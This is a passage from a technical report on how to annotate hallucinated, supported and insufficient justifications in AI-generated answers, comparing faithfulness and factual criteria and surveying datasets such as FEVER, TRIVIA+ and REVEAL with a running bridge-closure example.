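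The tag covers 13.5% of marked text passages, and 29% of those in question answering. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations in their summaries were erroneous. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first percentages include contradictions in the total and the tag does not guarantee that a claim is true. The models are also old. A larger share of the additions will probably be correct in a newer model with more factual knowledge, but a reader who has only the passage still cannot tell which ones.

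The stricter view is better for justifications. A justification should show how the evidence leads to the answer, and a true claim from elsewhere does not do that. A reader will not find the ministry inspection in the passage.

The model can still add outside knowledge if it indicates where that knowledge comes from. For example, it might write, "The passage gives cracks in the north pier as the reason. As general background, cracks can weaken a pier." The phrase "as general background" marks the second statement as outside knowledge, so an error in that statement would not make the justification hallucinated.

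The same reasoning applies to mistakes in the evidence. Chen and colleagues tell annotators to label a claim as supported if the article supports it, even when the claim is clearly wrong. If the passage gives 1987 as the year the bridge closed to lorries, but it actually closed in 1986, a justification that repeats 1987 is factually incorrect but not hallucinated.

### Two criteria for one label

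The strict and lenient views match the two criteria of Valjakka and colleagues set out earlier. The faithfulness criterion (y_faith) counts any claim that the evidence does not establish, and the factual criterion (y_fact) counts only claims that the evidence contradicts or that are specific, checkable and false. The table applies both to the bridge, with 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

| Justification | y_faith | y_fact |
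|---|---|---|
| "It was closed after cracks were found in the north pier." | 0 | 0 |
| "It was closed to lorries in 1987." | 0 | 0 |
| "It was closed to lorries in 1978 after cracks were found in the north pier." | 1 | 1 |
| "A 1986 ministry inspection found the cracks", if this is true | 1 | 0 |
| "A 1986 ministry inspection found the cracks", if this is false | 1 | 1 |
| "People had worried about the bridge for some time." | 1 | 0 |

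The insufficient justification in the second row passes both tests, since neither test measures whether the claims establish the answer. The two ministry rows contain the same sentence, so an annotator applying the factual criterion would have to search for records of the inspection. That criterion penalises specific details such as names, dates and numbers. The last justification is too vague for it, so it passes whether or not anyone had worried.

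Valjakka and colleagues measured how much the choice of criterion matters using 300 questions, drawn in roughly equal numbers from three datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question, giving 900 answers.

One annotator labelled all 900 for factual correctness, using the dataset's short reference answer and, where that did not settle a claim, Wikipedia or other web sources. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them and gave the same label to 271. Cohen's kappa was 0.808, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

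Seven model judges then labelled the same answers. One prompt used the faithfulness criterion, while another used the factual criterion and explained that a claim's absence from the reference does not make it a contradiction. When GPT-5.4 judged Llama-3-8B's answers, its kappa with the human labels rose from 0.306 with the first prompt to 0.779 with the second. It wrongly flagged 20 answers instead of 110, but missed 13 hallucinations instead of 1.

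The difference was even larger for Mistral-7B's answers. The published error counts imply that GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 under the faithfulness prompt, for a kappa of 0.021. The high count is understandable because a reference of one or two words supports little beyond what it states.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.712 on Llama-3-8B's answers with the faithfulness prompt and 0.764 with the factual prompt. It may have applied the faithfulness prompt more loosely than GPT-5.4 did, but the study did not identify the reason. Llama-3-8B, the weakest judge, agreed less with the human labels under the factual prompt on two of the three sets of answers.

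Besides using a different criterion, the factual prompt also had explicit rules and a decision tree, so clearer instructions could explain part of GPT-5.4's gain. To separate the effects of criterion and format, Valjakka and colleagues wrote each criterion in both formats and had GPT-5-mini judge all 900 answers with each prompt. The table gives GPT-5-mini's kappa with the human labels.

| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
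|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing from the faithfulness criterion to the factual one raised kappa by 0.305 with the short prompts and by 0.434 with the structured ones. Adding structure made almost no difference under the factual criterion and lowered agreement under the faithfulness criterion. The gain for GPT-5-mini therefore came from the change of criterion. The same is probably true of GPT-5.4, which this control did not include.

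A further experiment tested whether the extra material in the answers caused the false alarms, using 140 answers that both annotators had accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted everything except the core answer, without adding or changing any words. Human auditors rejected 2 of the shortened answers. The remaining 138 averaged 15.6 words, down from 48.4.

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 52.9% of the original answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. One answer that it flagged only before shortening named Melbourne as the city on the River Yarra and added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. The addition is true, but the reference contained only "Melbourne".

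These false alarms are errors only if the goal is factual correctness. Nobody labelled the answers by hand for faithfulness, so the study cannot show how well the judges applied that criterion. Valjakka and colleagues do not dispute that faithfulness can be the right target when the evidence is given. A model's justification is supposed to rest on the passage given as evidence, whereas a one-word reference was never meant to contain everything a good answer might include.

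### The four labels of TRIVIA+

TRIVIA+, the dataset that Chen and colleagues introduce, applies the faithfulness criterion to answers based on articles of up to 94,000 characters. Three models answered questions from five existing datasets, and annotators gave each sentence of an answer one of four labels:

- Supported: the article supports the sentence.
- Contradicted: the sentence directly conflicts with the article.
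- Not mentioned: the article neither confirms nor refutes the sentence.
- Supplementary: the sentence adds something that does not pertain to the question, such as a remark that the answer is based on the model's understanding of the article.

The "supplementary" label counts as faithful and covers sentences such as "I hope this helps", which no article confirms. With only the first three labels, an annotator applying a strict criterion would have to choose "not mentioned" for them, which counts as unfaithful.

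The "supplementary" label could also let unsupported claims through. After explaining the bridge's closure, a model might add "Many bridges of that age had similar cracks". An annotator might call this supplementary because it does not pertain to the question, but it is a factual claim that the passage does not support. The guidelines prevent this by allowing "supplementary" only when no other label applies, and by giving "not mentioned" priority when both seem to fit. The instructions for the study's model judge are clearer, because they limit the label to text that makes no specific factual claims.

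An answer is classified by the most severe label given to any of its sentences. In one example, a model gives the correct dates of the Battle of Gettysburg and rightly describes it as a turning point, but adds a casualty figure that is not in the article. The sentence with that figure is labelled "not mentioned", so the whole answer is unfaithful. Annotators accept supported statements even if they do not help to answer the question.

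Of the 3,224 answers in TRIVIA+, 1,123 (35%) are unfaithful. This rate is not an estimate of how often models hallucinate in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues selected the questions to find more hallucinations. They had the largest of the three models answer first, kept the questions where its answer shared very little wording with the reference answer, and then had the other two models answer those questions.

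The selection probably also affected the mix of hallucinations in the dataset. The published detection rates imply that 197 of the 224 unfaithful answers in one test set were contradicted and only 27 were "not mentioned", whereas baseless content was more common in the collection by Niu and colleagues. An answer that differs from the reference in nearly every word is more likely to be wrong in its main claim than to be correct with an invented detail. The strictest-label rule adds to the imbalance because it counts an answer with both faults as contradicted.

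The annotation was difficult even after two rounds of training. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, their label was right 89% of the time. The project therefore collected up to six labels per item. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.46 on items with three independent votes. That is well below the 0.808 that Valjakka and colleagues report, but their annotators mostly compared answers with short references, while the TRIVIA+ annotators had to search long articles.

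### Cases near the boundary

Annotators can mistake an inference for a hallucination. One TRIVIA+ article states that a company will "pick, pack, ship" products and provide customer service for them, and a model summarises this as handling fulfillment logistics. That phrase is not in the article, but the guidelines count the sentence as supported because it is a paraphrase. They also allow arithmetic and conclusions drawn from what the article states.

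According to another answer, the US water polo team scored on 3 of 5 shots with an extra player, but the retrieved text breaks off after "scoring on 3". The 5 may be right, but the text doesn't support it, so the sentence is "not mentioned". The cooked onions are harder to classify because some readers would assume that the onions are cooked. However, the word "cooked" adds a new detail, so the rule proposed earlier for permitted inferences would exclude it.

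TRIVIA+ annotators may look up general terms and concepts, but not specific events, dates or people, or anything the question asks for directly. An annotator could therefore look up what a bridge pier is, but not whether a ministry inspected this one.

In reported speech, both the statement and the speaker need checking. In one TRIVIA+ example, an article reports that "Docter" expected a fifth "Toy Story" film to surprise audiences. The model's answer attributes the same view to Pete Docter, Pixar's Chief Creative Officer. The guidelines label the sentence "not mentioned" because the article doesn't give his job title, even though the reported view is accurate.

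A model can also state as fact something that the passage only attributes to a source. If the bridge passage read "The council said that cracks had been found", a strict annotator would accept "The council reported cracks" but not "There were cracks", because the council might be wrong. The reverse mistake is to add a source, such as by writing "The council reported cracks" when the passage mentions no council.

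A response can take its numbers from the evidence and still get them wrong. A source used by Niu and colleagues recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. One response said the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks. A program that only checked whether the numbers appear in the source would miss this error, which the annotators marked as an evident conflict.

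Dates can make it hard to tell a contradiction from a lack of support. A TRIVIA+ article dated August 1, 2024 gives a bank's share price "today" as 39.53, and a model's answer gives the same price for August 8. The guidelines label this "contradicted" because the dates differ. Strictly, the claim is unsupported, since the price could have been the same a week later. The answer is unfaithful either way, but the choice of label would affect a count of contradictions.

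Projects differ in how they treat wrong citations for supported claims. Chen and colleagues tell annotators to ignore incorrect reference numbers, because the numbers are removed before users see the answer. The stricter guidelines for one of the two datasets in *Halluscoring 2026* label a response as hallucinated if its main conclusion is right but a supporting number, date, quotation or citation is wrong.

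If readers will see the citation, the stricter rule fits justifications better, because readers will expect the cited document to contain the claim. If the model cites a second document for the cracks, but that document covers only the repainting, a reader who checks it will find no mention of them. This is still a lesser fault than inventing the cracks, so a separate tag for citation errors would be useful.

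Hedged statements are harder to judge, because a model that writes "perhaps" has not fully committed to the claim. Valjakka and colleagues do not count "I am not sure" as a hallucination, and in the other *Halluscoring 2026* dataset, a wrong answer that admits uncertainty is a different kind of error. A hedged claim in a justification is hallucinated if the model attributes it to evidence that does not support it. "Perhaps an inspector found the cracks" is a guess that the model does not attribute to the passage. "The passage suggests that an inspector found the cracks" also sounds cautious, but it is hallucinated because the passage does not suggest this.

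Not every hedged claim should be exempt from the "hallucinated" label, because a model could then avoid the label by adding "probably" to each sentence. A guess that is not presented as evidence should not make a justification hallucinated, but it should not count as support for the answer either. A justification that contains only such guesses is insufficient.

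## Insufficient justifications

Annotation guidelines use "insufficient" and similar words for three different faults, and the bridge passage can illustrate each of them:

- The evidence does not settle the question. If someone asks who paid for the repairs, the passage is no help, because it names no payer and does not even mention repairs.
- The justification leaves out a step or item that it needs. Asked why the bridge was closed to lorries, a model writes "It was closed to lorries in 1987." The passage gives the reason, but the justification does not.
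- The evidence supports only part of a sentence. A model writes "It was closed to lorries in 1987 after a ministry inspection found cracks in the north pier." The passage supports all of this except the ministry inspection.

Under the definitions used here, only the missing reason makes a justification insufficient. The question about the repairs is a case of insufficient evidence, which depends on the passage and the question, not on the model's output. The sentence about the ministry inspection has only partial support, so a justification that contains it is hallucinated. The distinction matters because each fault has a different fix. Insufficient evidence requires another document, a missing reason requires another sentence, and a partly supported sentence requires a deletion.

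### Evidence that does not settle the question

The label "not enough info" comes from FEVER. Annotators working for Thorne and colleagues chose it when nothing in Wikipedia settled the claim but another public source might. They flagged a claim as ambiguous if no public source could settle it, for example because it was vague. Given only the bridge passage, "The council paid for the repairs" would be "not enough info", since the council's accounts might settle it. "The bridge was popular" would be ambiguous, because "popular" is too vague to check under the guidelines.

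To label a claim in FEVER, annotators asked whether the sentences they had selected would by themselves give them strong reason to believe it true or false. This tests sufficiency as well as support. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA needs two sentences from different Wikipedia pages, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and one giving that county's rank. A system gets credit for labeling the claim "supported" only if it returns both sentences. About 17% of the claims in FEVER need several sentences combined.

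In FEVER, a verdict of "not enough info" earns credit without any evidence. The test set has equal numbers of the three labels, so a system that always gave this verdict would score 33.3%, which is more than the first FEVER system scored when it also had to find the right evidence sentences. A benchmark that accepts this verdict should therefore also check the reason given for it.

Evidence can also seem to be missing because nobody has looked thoroughly enough. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. For 1% of the data, expert annotators with no time limit searched for every relevant sentence, and the regular annotators had found 72.36% of that evidence. Many of the missed sentences were redundant. For example, an expert added 34 sentences for the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, most of them film listings. *The Fact Extraction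 and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), a report on a contest that used this data, describes the annotators' evidence as often incomplete. The organisers extended the test set with evidence that the competing systems had retrieved but the annotators had not selected.

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to question answering. Its "context" is the text that a system retrieves and gives to the model, which this report calls the evidence. A question Q and its context C have sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ to Q is plausible given the information in C.

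A′ has to be the right kind of answer, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born, but it need not be true. An annotator can therefore apply the definition without knowing the correct answer, and a system can apply it before answering.

The examples set a fairly high bar for "plausible". "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Inferring the country from this requires some knowledge of geography, so Joren and colleagues allow more background knowledge than Thorne and colleagues did in the Shakira case. They also count contradictory context as insufficient. If a second document gave repainting as the reason for the bridge's closure, the two together would be insufficient unless something in them showed which to believe.

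With this definition, a developer can tell whether a wrong answer began with retrieval or with the model. If the context was sufficient, the model failed to use it. Otherwise, retrieval failed, and the model also erred by answering instead of declining or asking for more context.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro sort the questions in three benchmarks by whether their context was sufficient, after it had matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult test cases. In their sample from MuSiQue, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context. Models often answered such questions wrongly instead of declining, and retrieved text made them less likely to decline overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without the text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% without it and 18.6% with it. Part of that drop is desirable because the text did answer some of the questions.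 The models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

The larger models still correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. For others, the model probably supplied a missing fact from its training, as when the context listed the actresses in a film but not the television role the question asked about. Such an answer cannot have a correct justification, because the evidence does not establish it.

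The value of such an answer depends on the task. Joren and colleagues point out that a system that declined whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers. They combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to answer, which increased the proportion of given answers that were correct by 2–10%. This is sensible for a trivia service, but it does not help someone who needs to trace the answer back to the evidence.

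If the answer has to come from the evidence, the correct reply to the question about the repairs is that the passage does not contain the answer. This reply needs a justification like any other:

| Answer to "Who paid for the repairs?" | Justification | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is not in the passage." | "It covers the opening, the cracks and the closure, but no repairs or payments." | Correct |
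| "The answer is not in the passage." | "The bridge opened in 1932." | Insufficient |
| "The council." | "Cracks were found in the north pier." | Insufficient |
| "The council." | "According to the passage, the council paid." | Hallucinated |

The correct justification makes a claim about the whole passage, so an annotator has to read all of it to check the claim. A model can also decline to give a reason when it shouldn't. A reply that the passage gives no reason for the closure to lorries is a hallucinated justification because it contradicts the passage.

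### Missing steps and items

Even when the evidence settles the question, a justification can use too little of it. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* labels such omissions separately from hallucinations. The researchers gave a model one to three arguments on each side of a disputed question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and asked for a neutral response that included all of them and no others. A response has a hallucination if it contains an argument that is not on the list, and a coverage error if it leaves out a listed argument completely.

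To get more examples, the researchers created errors without changing the responses. When they deleted an argument from the list for an error-free response, that argument became a hallucination in the response. When they added an argument to the list instead, the same response had a coverage error. An annotator therefore has to look for each part of the response in the evidence and for each required part of the evidence in the response.

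Requiring a justification to cover all the evidence is stricter than requiring it to be sufficient. Full coverage is useful when a user wants every main argument, but a justification for the bridge's closure can omit the opening date and still be sufficient. The two requirements are the same only when the answer is about everything in the evidence, such as "These are the arguments on each side."

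A response can also be complete and still have no basis in the evidence. In *CXReasonAgent* (Lee, Yoon and Choi, 2026), a model judge checked whether answers to questions about chest X-rays fully addressed the question, whatever their accuracy, and whether they matched measurements that software had taken from the image. Three models that worked directly from the image fully addressed the question in 98% to 99% of their answers but matched the measurements in only 43% to 58%. One put the ratio of heart width to lung width at about 0.6 and diagnosed an enlarged heart, but the software had measured a normal 0.42. A grader who checked only for completeness would pass that answer because it gives a measurement and a conclusion that follows from it.

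Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset*, turn completeness into a score. They gave models a French or German claim, the verdict of professional fact-checkers and evidence extracted from the fact-checkers' article, and asked for a justification of the verdict. Annotators started from 10 points and made these deductions:

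| Fault | Points lost each time | Most points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a key step from claim to evidence or from evidence to verdict | 1 | 3 |
| Ignores important counter-evidence | 2 | 4 |
| Asserts something without citing an item of evidence for it | 1 | 3 |

Facts from outside the evidence cost two points each under a separate correctness score, so this rubric also keeps omission apart from invention.

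The deduction for omitting counter-evidence catches a fault that checking each claim separately misses. For example, a justification may quote the document that gives the cracks as the cause but leave out the one that gives repainting.

Points are less useful for deciding whether a justification is sufficient. "It was closed to lorries in 1987" skips one step, so it would lose only one of its ten points, although it does not explain the closure. Under the scale's written descriptions it would score much lower, because reasoning with missing steps gets about 5 points. A yes-or-no decision depends on whether the answer still follows without the missing step, not on how many steps are missing.

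### Missing the evidence or misreading it

A model may leave out a step because it never found the relevant evidence, or because it found the evidence and misread it. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) examined these two causes in wrong answers. Its system picks paragraphs by title, reads up to six of them and then answers from what it has read. Two small models, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini, used this system to answer 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The benchmarks label the paragraphs that each question requires.

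Of the 6,000 answers, 2,758 counted as errors. The system missed at least one required paragraph in 1,248 of these cases (45.25%) and read every required paragraph in the other 1,510. The share with a missed paragraph ranged from 7.54% to 67.69% depending on the benchmark and model.

Some of the 2,758 answers marked as errors were probably correct. Diehl and Lim used exact-match scoring, which ignores only minor differences in form, so a correct answer worded differently from the reference counts as wrong. The 1,510 cases therefore cannot all be attributed to misreading.

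A missed paragraph was not always the cause of an error either. When Diehl and Lim supplied the missing paragraphs and had the models answer again, 26.84% of the 1,248 answers became exact matches, compared with 1.36% when the models answered again from the same text. The added evidence clearly helped, but most of the answers still did not match.

The models were also poor at detecting whether they had enough evidence. Diehl and Lim let them request more paragraphs on any of the 6,000 questions, and they requested more on 2,915. In about half of those cases, the models had already received everything the question required.

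In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) studied evidence within a single document. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro quote evidence and then choose a label for 300 items from each of five datasets in which people had marked the key evidence. For each wrong label, they checked whether the model had quoted the marked evidence and whether it chose the right label once the prompt pointed that evidence out. The table gives the counts for GPT-4.

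| Dataset | Missed the evidence, right when shown it | Missed the evidence, still wrong when shown it | Quoted the evidence, right when shown only that evidence marked | Quoted the evidence, still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 5 | 10 | 9 | 17 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 5 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 0 | 5 | 26 | 46 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 40 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
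| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

When GPT-4 chose the wrong label on the first three datasets, it had usually quoted the key evidence. Elbakian and Carton attribute the 30 SciFact cases to confounding evidence, which is other quoted material that misled the model. On HealthFC, most of GPT-4's errors occurred because it missed evidence that it could interpret. Gemini's errors tended to be of the same kind on every dataset.

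A justification can leave out the marked evidence and still be sufficient. Elbakian and Carton removed the marked evidence from documents where a model had quoted little of it. GPT-4 still chose the right label in 237 of 369 such cases, which they take as a sign that the documents contained other usable evidence. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since the datasets have only two or three labels. Even so, an annotator should not call a justification insufficient just because it lacks the expected sentence, since the claims it does contain may be enough.

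When a system selects its own evidence, annotators also need to know whether to judge its output against what it read or everything it could have read. Suppose a system had access to both sentences of the bridge passage but read only the one about the opening. The system is right to decline if annotators consider only that sentence, because the evidence is insufficient, but it has missed the reason for the closure if they consider the whole passage. Judging against the single sentence shows whether the model handled its evidence properly, while a developer who wants to improve retrieval needs the comparison with the whole passage.

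### For and against a partial label

Projects that grade whole sentences often have a label for partial support, as Thakur and colleagues' scale does. This label covers both missing citations and invented claims. Suppose a model writes "A ministry inspection found cracks in the north pier" and cites the bridge passage, which supports the cracks but not the inspection. If another document in the evidence describes the inspection, the model has only left out a citation, but if no document does, it has invented the inspection. An annotator who compares the sentence only with the cited passage will choose "partial support" in both cases.

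Omitting words can create an unsupported claim. If the passage says that a bridge closed to lorries in 1987, the justification "The bridge closed in 1987" is unsupported because it implies that cars could not cross either.

There are good reasons to keep the label. Annotators can apply it quickly because they do not have to divide each sentence into claims, which is sometimes hard. It also separates a mostly accurate sentence from a wholly invented one, which a yes-or-no label cannot do. A reviewer with little time can use it to find the sentences that need a closer look.

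One objection is that the label depends on punctuation. In "Cracks were found in the north pier. A ministry inspection found them", the evidence supports the first sentence but not the inspection in the second. Joined with "and", they become a single partly supported sentence with the same content. The label also covers both a sentence with one unsupported detail in ten and a sentence with nine in ten, and it does not distinguish details the evidence contradicts from those it does not mention.

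Partial errors may also be harder to detect. The study of controversial topics grouped slight changes of meaning, such as "consensus" becoming "unanimity", with partly covered arguments as "ambiguous errors". The researchers measured how well a trained language model could tell faulty responses from clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.953 on full hallucinations and 0.851 on ambiguous ones. For coverage errors, it scored 0.905 on full errors and 0.756 on ambiguous ones. However, the ambiguous group also includes repeated arguments and arguments assigned to the wrong side, so the comparison does not isolate partial errors. A simple word-overlap method also did slightly better on ambiguous coverage errors than on full ones.

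The case against the "partial support" label is stronger for justifications. A single unsupported claim makes a justification hallucinated, so an annotator has to find that claim anyway. Annotators can still mark a sentence as "partial support" at first, then replace the mark with a label for each claim. A project that keeps it as a final label should at least record whether the unsupported part is absent from the cited document or from all of the evidence.

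### How much detail is enough

Whether a justification is sufficient depends partly on what its reader already knows. If K stands for that background knowledge, the sufficiency condition becomes c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₙ ∧ K ⊨ a. The more K contains, the shorter the justification can be.

FEVER's guidelines include the example claim that Colin Firth is a Gemini. His Wikipedia page gives his date of birth as 10 September 1960, which is enough for a reader who knows the zodiac to reject the claim. FEVER's annotators could not rely on such knowledge, so they also had to select a sentence giving the dates of Gemini, 21 May to 21 June.

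Most adults would accept the cracks in the north pier as a full explanation of why the bridge closed to lorries. A child might also need to know that lorries are heavy. An engineer might want to know how deep the cracks were, but the justification can leave that further question unanswered and still be sufficient.

Projects also differ widely in how much they require a justification to include. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to select the minimum evidence needed to settle the claim and to take the first sentence if several served equally well. Hüsünbeyi and colleagues want a justification to cover all the major evidence and every key step. The minimum suits someone checking one answer quickly, while the fuller version suits a published fact-check, whose readers may dispute the verdict. The X-ray system built by Lee and colleagues lets the user choose some of the detail. It states the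 measurement, the clinical criterion and the conclusion, and draws the measurement on the image if the user asks.

Annotators find completeness hard to judge even after training. Hüsünbeyi and colleagues had two people score justifications for 50 German claims. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient read much like kappa, was 0.419 for correctness and only 0.108 for completeness. Hüsünbeyi and colleagues attribute the low coefficients mainly to scores that fell in a narrow range. But the two annotators' scores also differed more on completeness (1.32 points on average) than on correctness (0.73). One likely reason is that the guidelines refer to "key" steps and "salient" counter-evidence without specifying a reader. Annotators could apply those words more consistently if the guidelines described the intended reader and what they already know.

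## Writing the coding rules

Annotators work from a codebook, which defines the labels and gives the rules for applying them. Most of the rules cover what the definitions leave open, such as how much text to label at once, what to check first and which label to choose when two fit.

### Choosing what to label

A project can ask for one label per justification, per sentence, per reasoning step or per claim.

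| Unit | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole justification | Annotators make one quick decision and can judge whether the reasons are enough. | Nobody records which claim failed, and small errors are easy to forgive. |
| Sentence | The boundaries are already there. | A sentence can mix a supported claim with an invented one. |
| Reasoning step | Annotators can judge facts and inferences separately. | It only works if the model writes in steps. |
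| Claim | The label shows exactly what is wrong. | Splitting takes time, and annotators may split the same sentence differently. |

A codebook for the three labels needs two of these units, the claim and the whole justification. Support is easiest to check claim by claim, but only a whole justification can be sufficient or insufficient. Results from *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how experts grade long answers to clinical questions, fit this division. When the experts judged sentences instead of whole answers, their agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 to about 0.9, but agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, probably because a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer.

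*LongEval* (2023) found that people agree more about faithfulness when they judge small units of a long summary than when they rate all of it. Annotators who give one label to a long text may also not apply the rule that a single unsupported claim is enough to fail it.

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this on four collections of model-written texts, mostly summaries, each with one human label per text. Five language models each judged every sentence separately. The researchers then scored each text by the minimum, which fails a text if any sentence fails, and by the mean, the share of sentences that pass. If the human annotators had applied the strict rule and the models were accurate enough, the minimum should have matched the human labels better. The mean matched better for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

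Errors by the models could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the minimum more than the mean. Zhang and colleagues therefore labelled a sample of sentences by hand and found that the models' error rates were low enough for the test to work. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in texts that people had accepted, and found that 61 were unsupported.

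Labelling by sentence does not remove the problem. When the researchers split sentences from two further datasets into about five claims each, the mean again matched the human sentence labels better for every model. One accepted sentence cited Resolution 20-0386 where the source had 21-0386. However, only 9 of the 20 rejected sentences they checked at this level contained a real error, so model mistakes probably explain part of this result.

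Checking support claim by claim is the safest approach, but also the slowest. For *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro drafted a list of claims for each response and two annotators corrected it. This took an average of 35.7 seconds per sentence, plus 48.2 seconds to settle differences. The responses contained an average of 25.6 claims, each of which still had to be checked against the evidence.

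Under that project's guidelines, annotators work out pronouns from earlier text only, so that later sentences cannot fill in what a claim means. They also attach each citation only to the claims it covers. Without this rule, each claim would be linked to every citation in its sentence, including those meant for other claims.

Splitting can also change what the model wrote. If an annotator drops "to lorries" from the claim about the closure, the new claim is unsupported because of the annotator's error, not the model's. A splitting prompt in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) guards against this by requiring every name, number, date, place and qualifier to appear in some claim, with nothing added. The number of claims varies with the content. The same work found larger losses with a fixed set of six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how), which can break a short statement into pieces too vague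 to check.

To save time, a project can label only some of the sentences. *CQA-Eval* found that this gave comparable results at half the cost. Partial labelling is reasonable for comparing the average quality of several systems, but not for deciding whether one justification is hallucinated, because the invented claim may be in an unlabelled sentence.

The codebook has to state whether to judge a claim by faithfulness or by factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues point out that using smaller units does not settle this.

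### REVEAL's protocol

Jacovi and colleagues published REVEAL, a dataset of model-written reasoning chains, with a detailed protocol for labelling the steps. Three models answered questions from four datasets, which covered general yes-or-no questions, questions that combine two facts, the plausibility of sentences about sport, and numerical estimates. Each sentence of an answer is a step, and the last step gives the final answer. The main part of the dataset has 1,002 chains and 3,360 steps in total.

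Annotators ask up to four questions about each step:

1. **Relevance:** Could the step help to answer the question?
2. **Type:** Does it introduce new information, draw an inference from the question or earlier steps, or do both?
3. **Attribution:** If it introduces information, does a given Wikipedia paragraph fully support it, partly support it, contradict it or leave it unsupported? Annotators read up to three paragraphs and stop when one fully supports or contradicts the step.
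4. **Logic:** If it draws an inference, does the inference follow from the question and the earlier steps? A step that comes after a faulty inference has no defined logic label.

A chain about the bridge would get these labels, with the bridge passage in place of the Wikipedia paragraphs:

| Step | Type | Attribution | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A ministry inspection found cracks in the north pier." | Information | Partial or unsupported | – |
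| "The bridge was closed to lorries after the cracks were found." | Information | Full | – |
| "So the cracks were the reason for the closure." | Inference | – | Correct |

Annotators could label the first step either "partially" or "unsupported". The questionnaire defines "partially" to mean that the evidence supports everything important in the step, and "unsupported" to mean that something important is missing. The choice therefore depends on whether they consider the ministry inspection important, and annotators often disagreed about the boundary between these labels. The three-way label is the same in both cases, because the justification is hallucinated either way.

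REVEAL is also more lenient about irrelevant steps, which do not invalidate a chain. A correct chain stays correct if the sentence "The bridge was painted green" is added to it. Under the definitions used here, that sentence makes the justification hallucinated if the model presents it as coming from the passage. A project that borrows the protocol should therefore check irrelevant steps for support too.

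Jacovi and colleagues divide the four questions between two annotation tasks. In one, annotators read the question and the whole chain and label relevance, type and logic. In the other, they first decide whether a single step needs evidence and, if it does, compare it with evidence paragraphs. The tasks are separate because checking attribution requires reading a paragraph closely and ignoring everything else, while checking logic requires thinking about the whole argument and noticing what is missing.

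Separating the tasks also lets different people do them, and some annotators did only one. Five annotators from a pool of 13 completed each task for nearly every chain. The researchers themselves filled gaps in about 5% of the labels, with three annotations per task. Annotators wrote a short reason for their labels, which helped the researchers spot misunderstandings and give feedback.

All this made annotation slow, at 300 to 600 seconds per step. If that is the time for one annotator, five annotations of a step took 25 to 50 minutes of work.

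### Judging logic as if the facts were true

In the logic task, annotators assume that every fact in the chain is true. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a model's answer to whether California or Texas has more people. The model gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The Texas figure and the conclusion are wrong, but annotators label the inference correct because the conclusion follows from the two figures. Philosophers call such an argument valid but not sound.

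Without this assumption, annotators would count one mistake as three errors, first when the model states the wrong figure, then when it compares the populations, and then in the final answer. A developer reading the labels could not tell whether the model had a fact wrong or could not compare two numbers. The assumption also means logic annotators do not have to look up any populations.

Some steps both introduce a fact and draw an inference. For these, annotators assume the facts are right when they judge the logic, and assume the earlier inferences are right when they judge the facts.

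The same method works for sufficiency. An annotator can suppose that all the claims in a justification are true and ask whether the answer follows. The invented ministry order passes this test, so a justification that passes may still be hallucinated, and someone also needs to check its claims against the evidence.

### What the REVEAL labels look like

The chains come from GPT-3 and two other models of that period, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Only 43.8% of the attribution steps were fully attributable to a retrieved paragraph, and 38.6% were unsupported, while 87.5% of the logic steps were labelled correct. Of the chains, 77.3% had at least one step that was not fully attributable and 18.5% had a faulty inference. These figures leave out the 18% of chains that had a step on which fewer than three annotators agreed.

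Even for those models, the figures do not measure how often a justification fails when the evidence is given. The models answered from what they had learned in training, and the researchers searched Wikipedia for evidence afterwards, so a step could be labelled unsupported because the search had missed the right paragraph.

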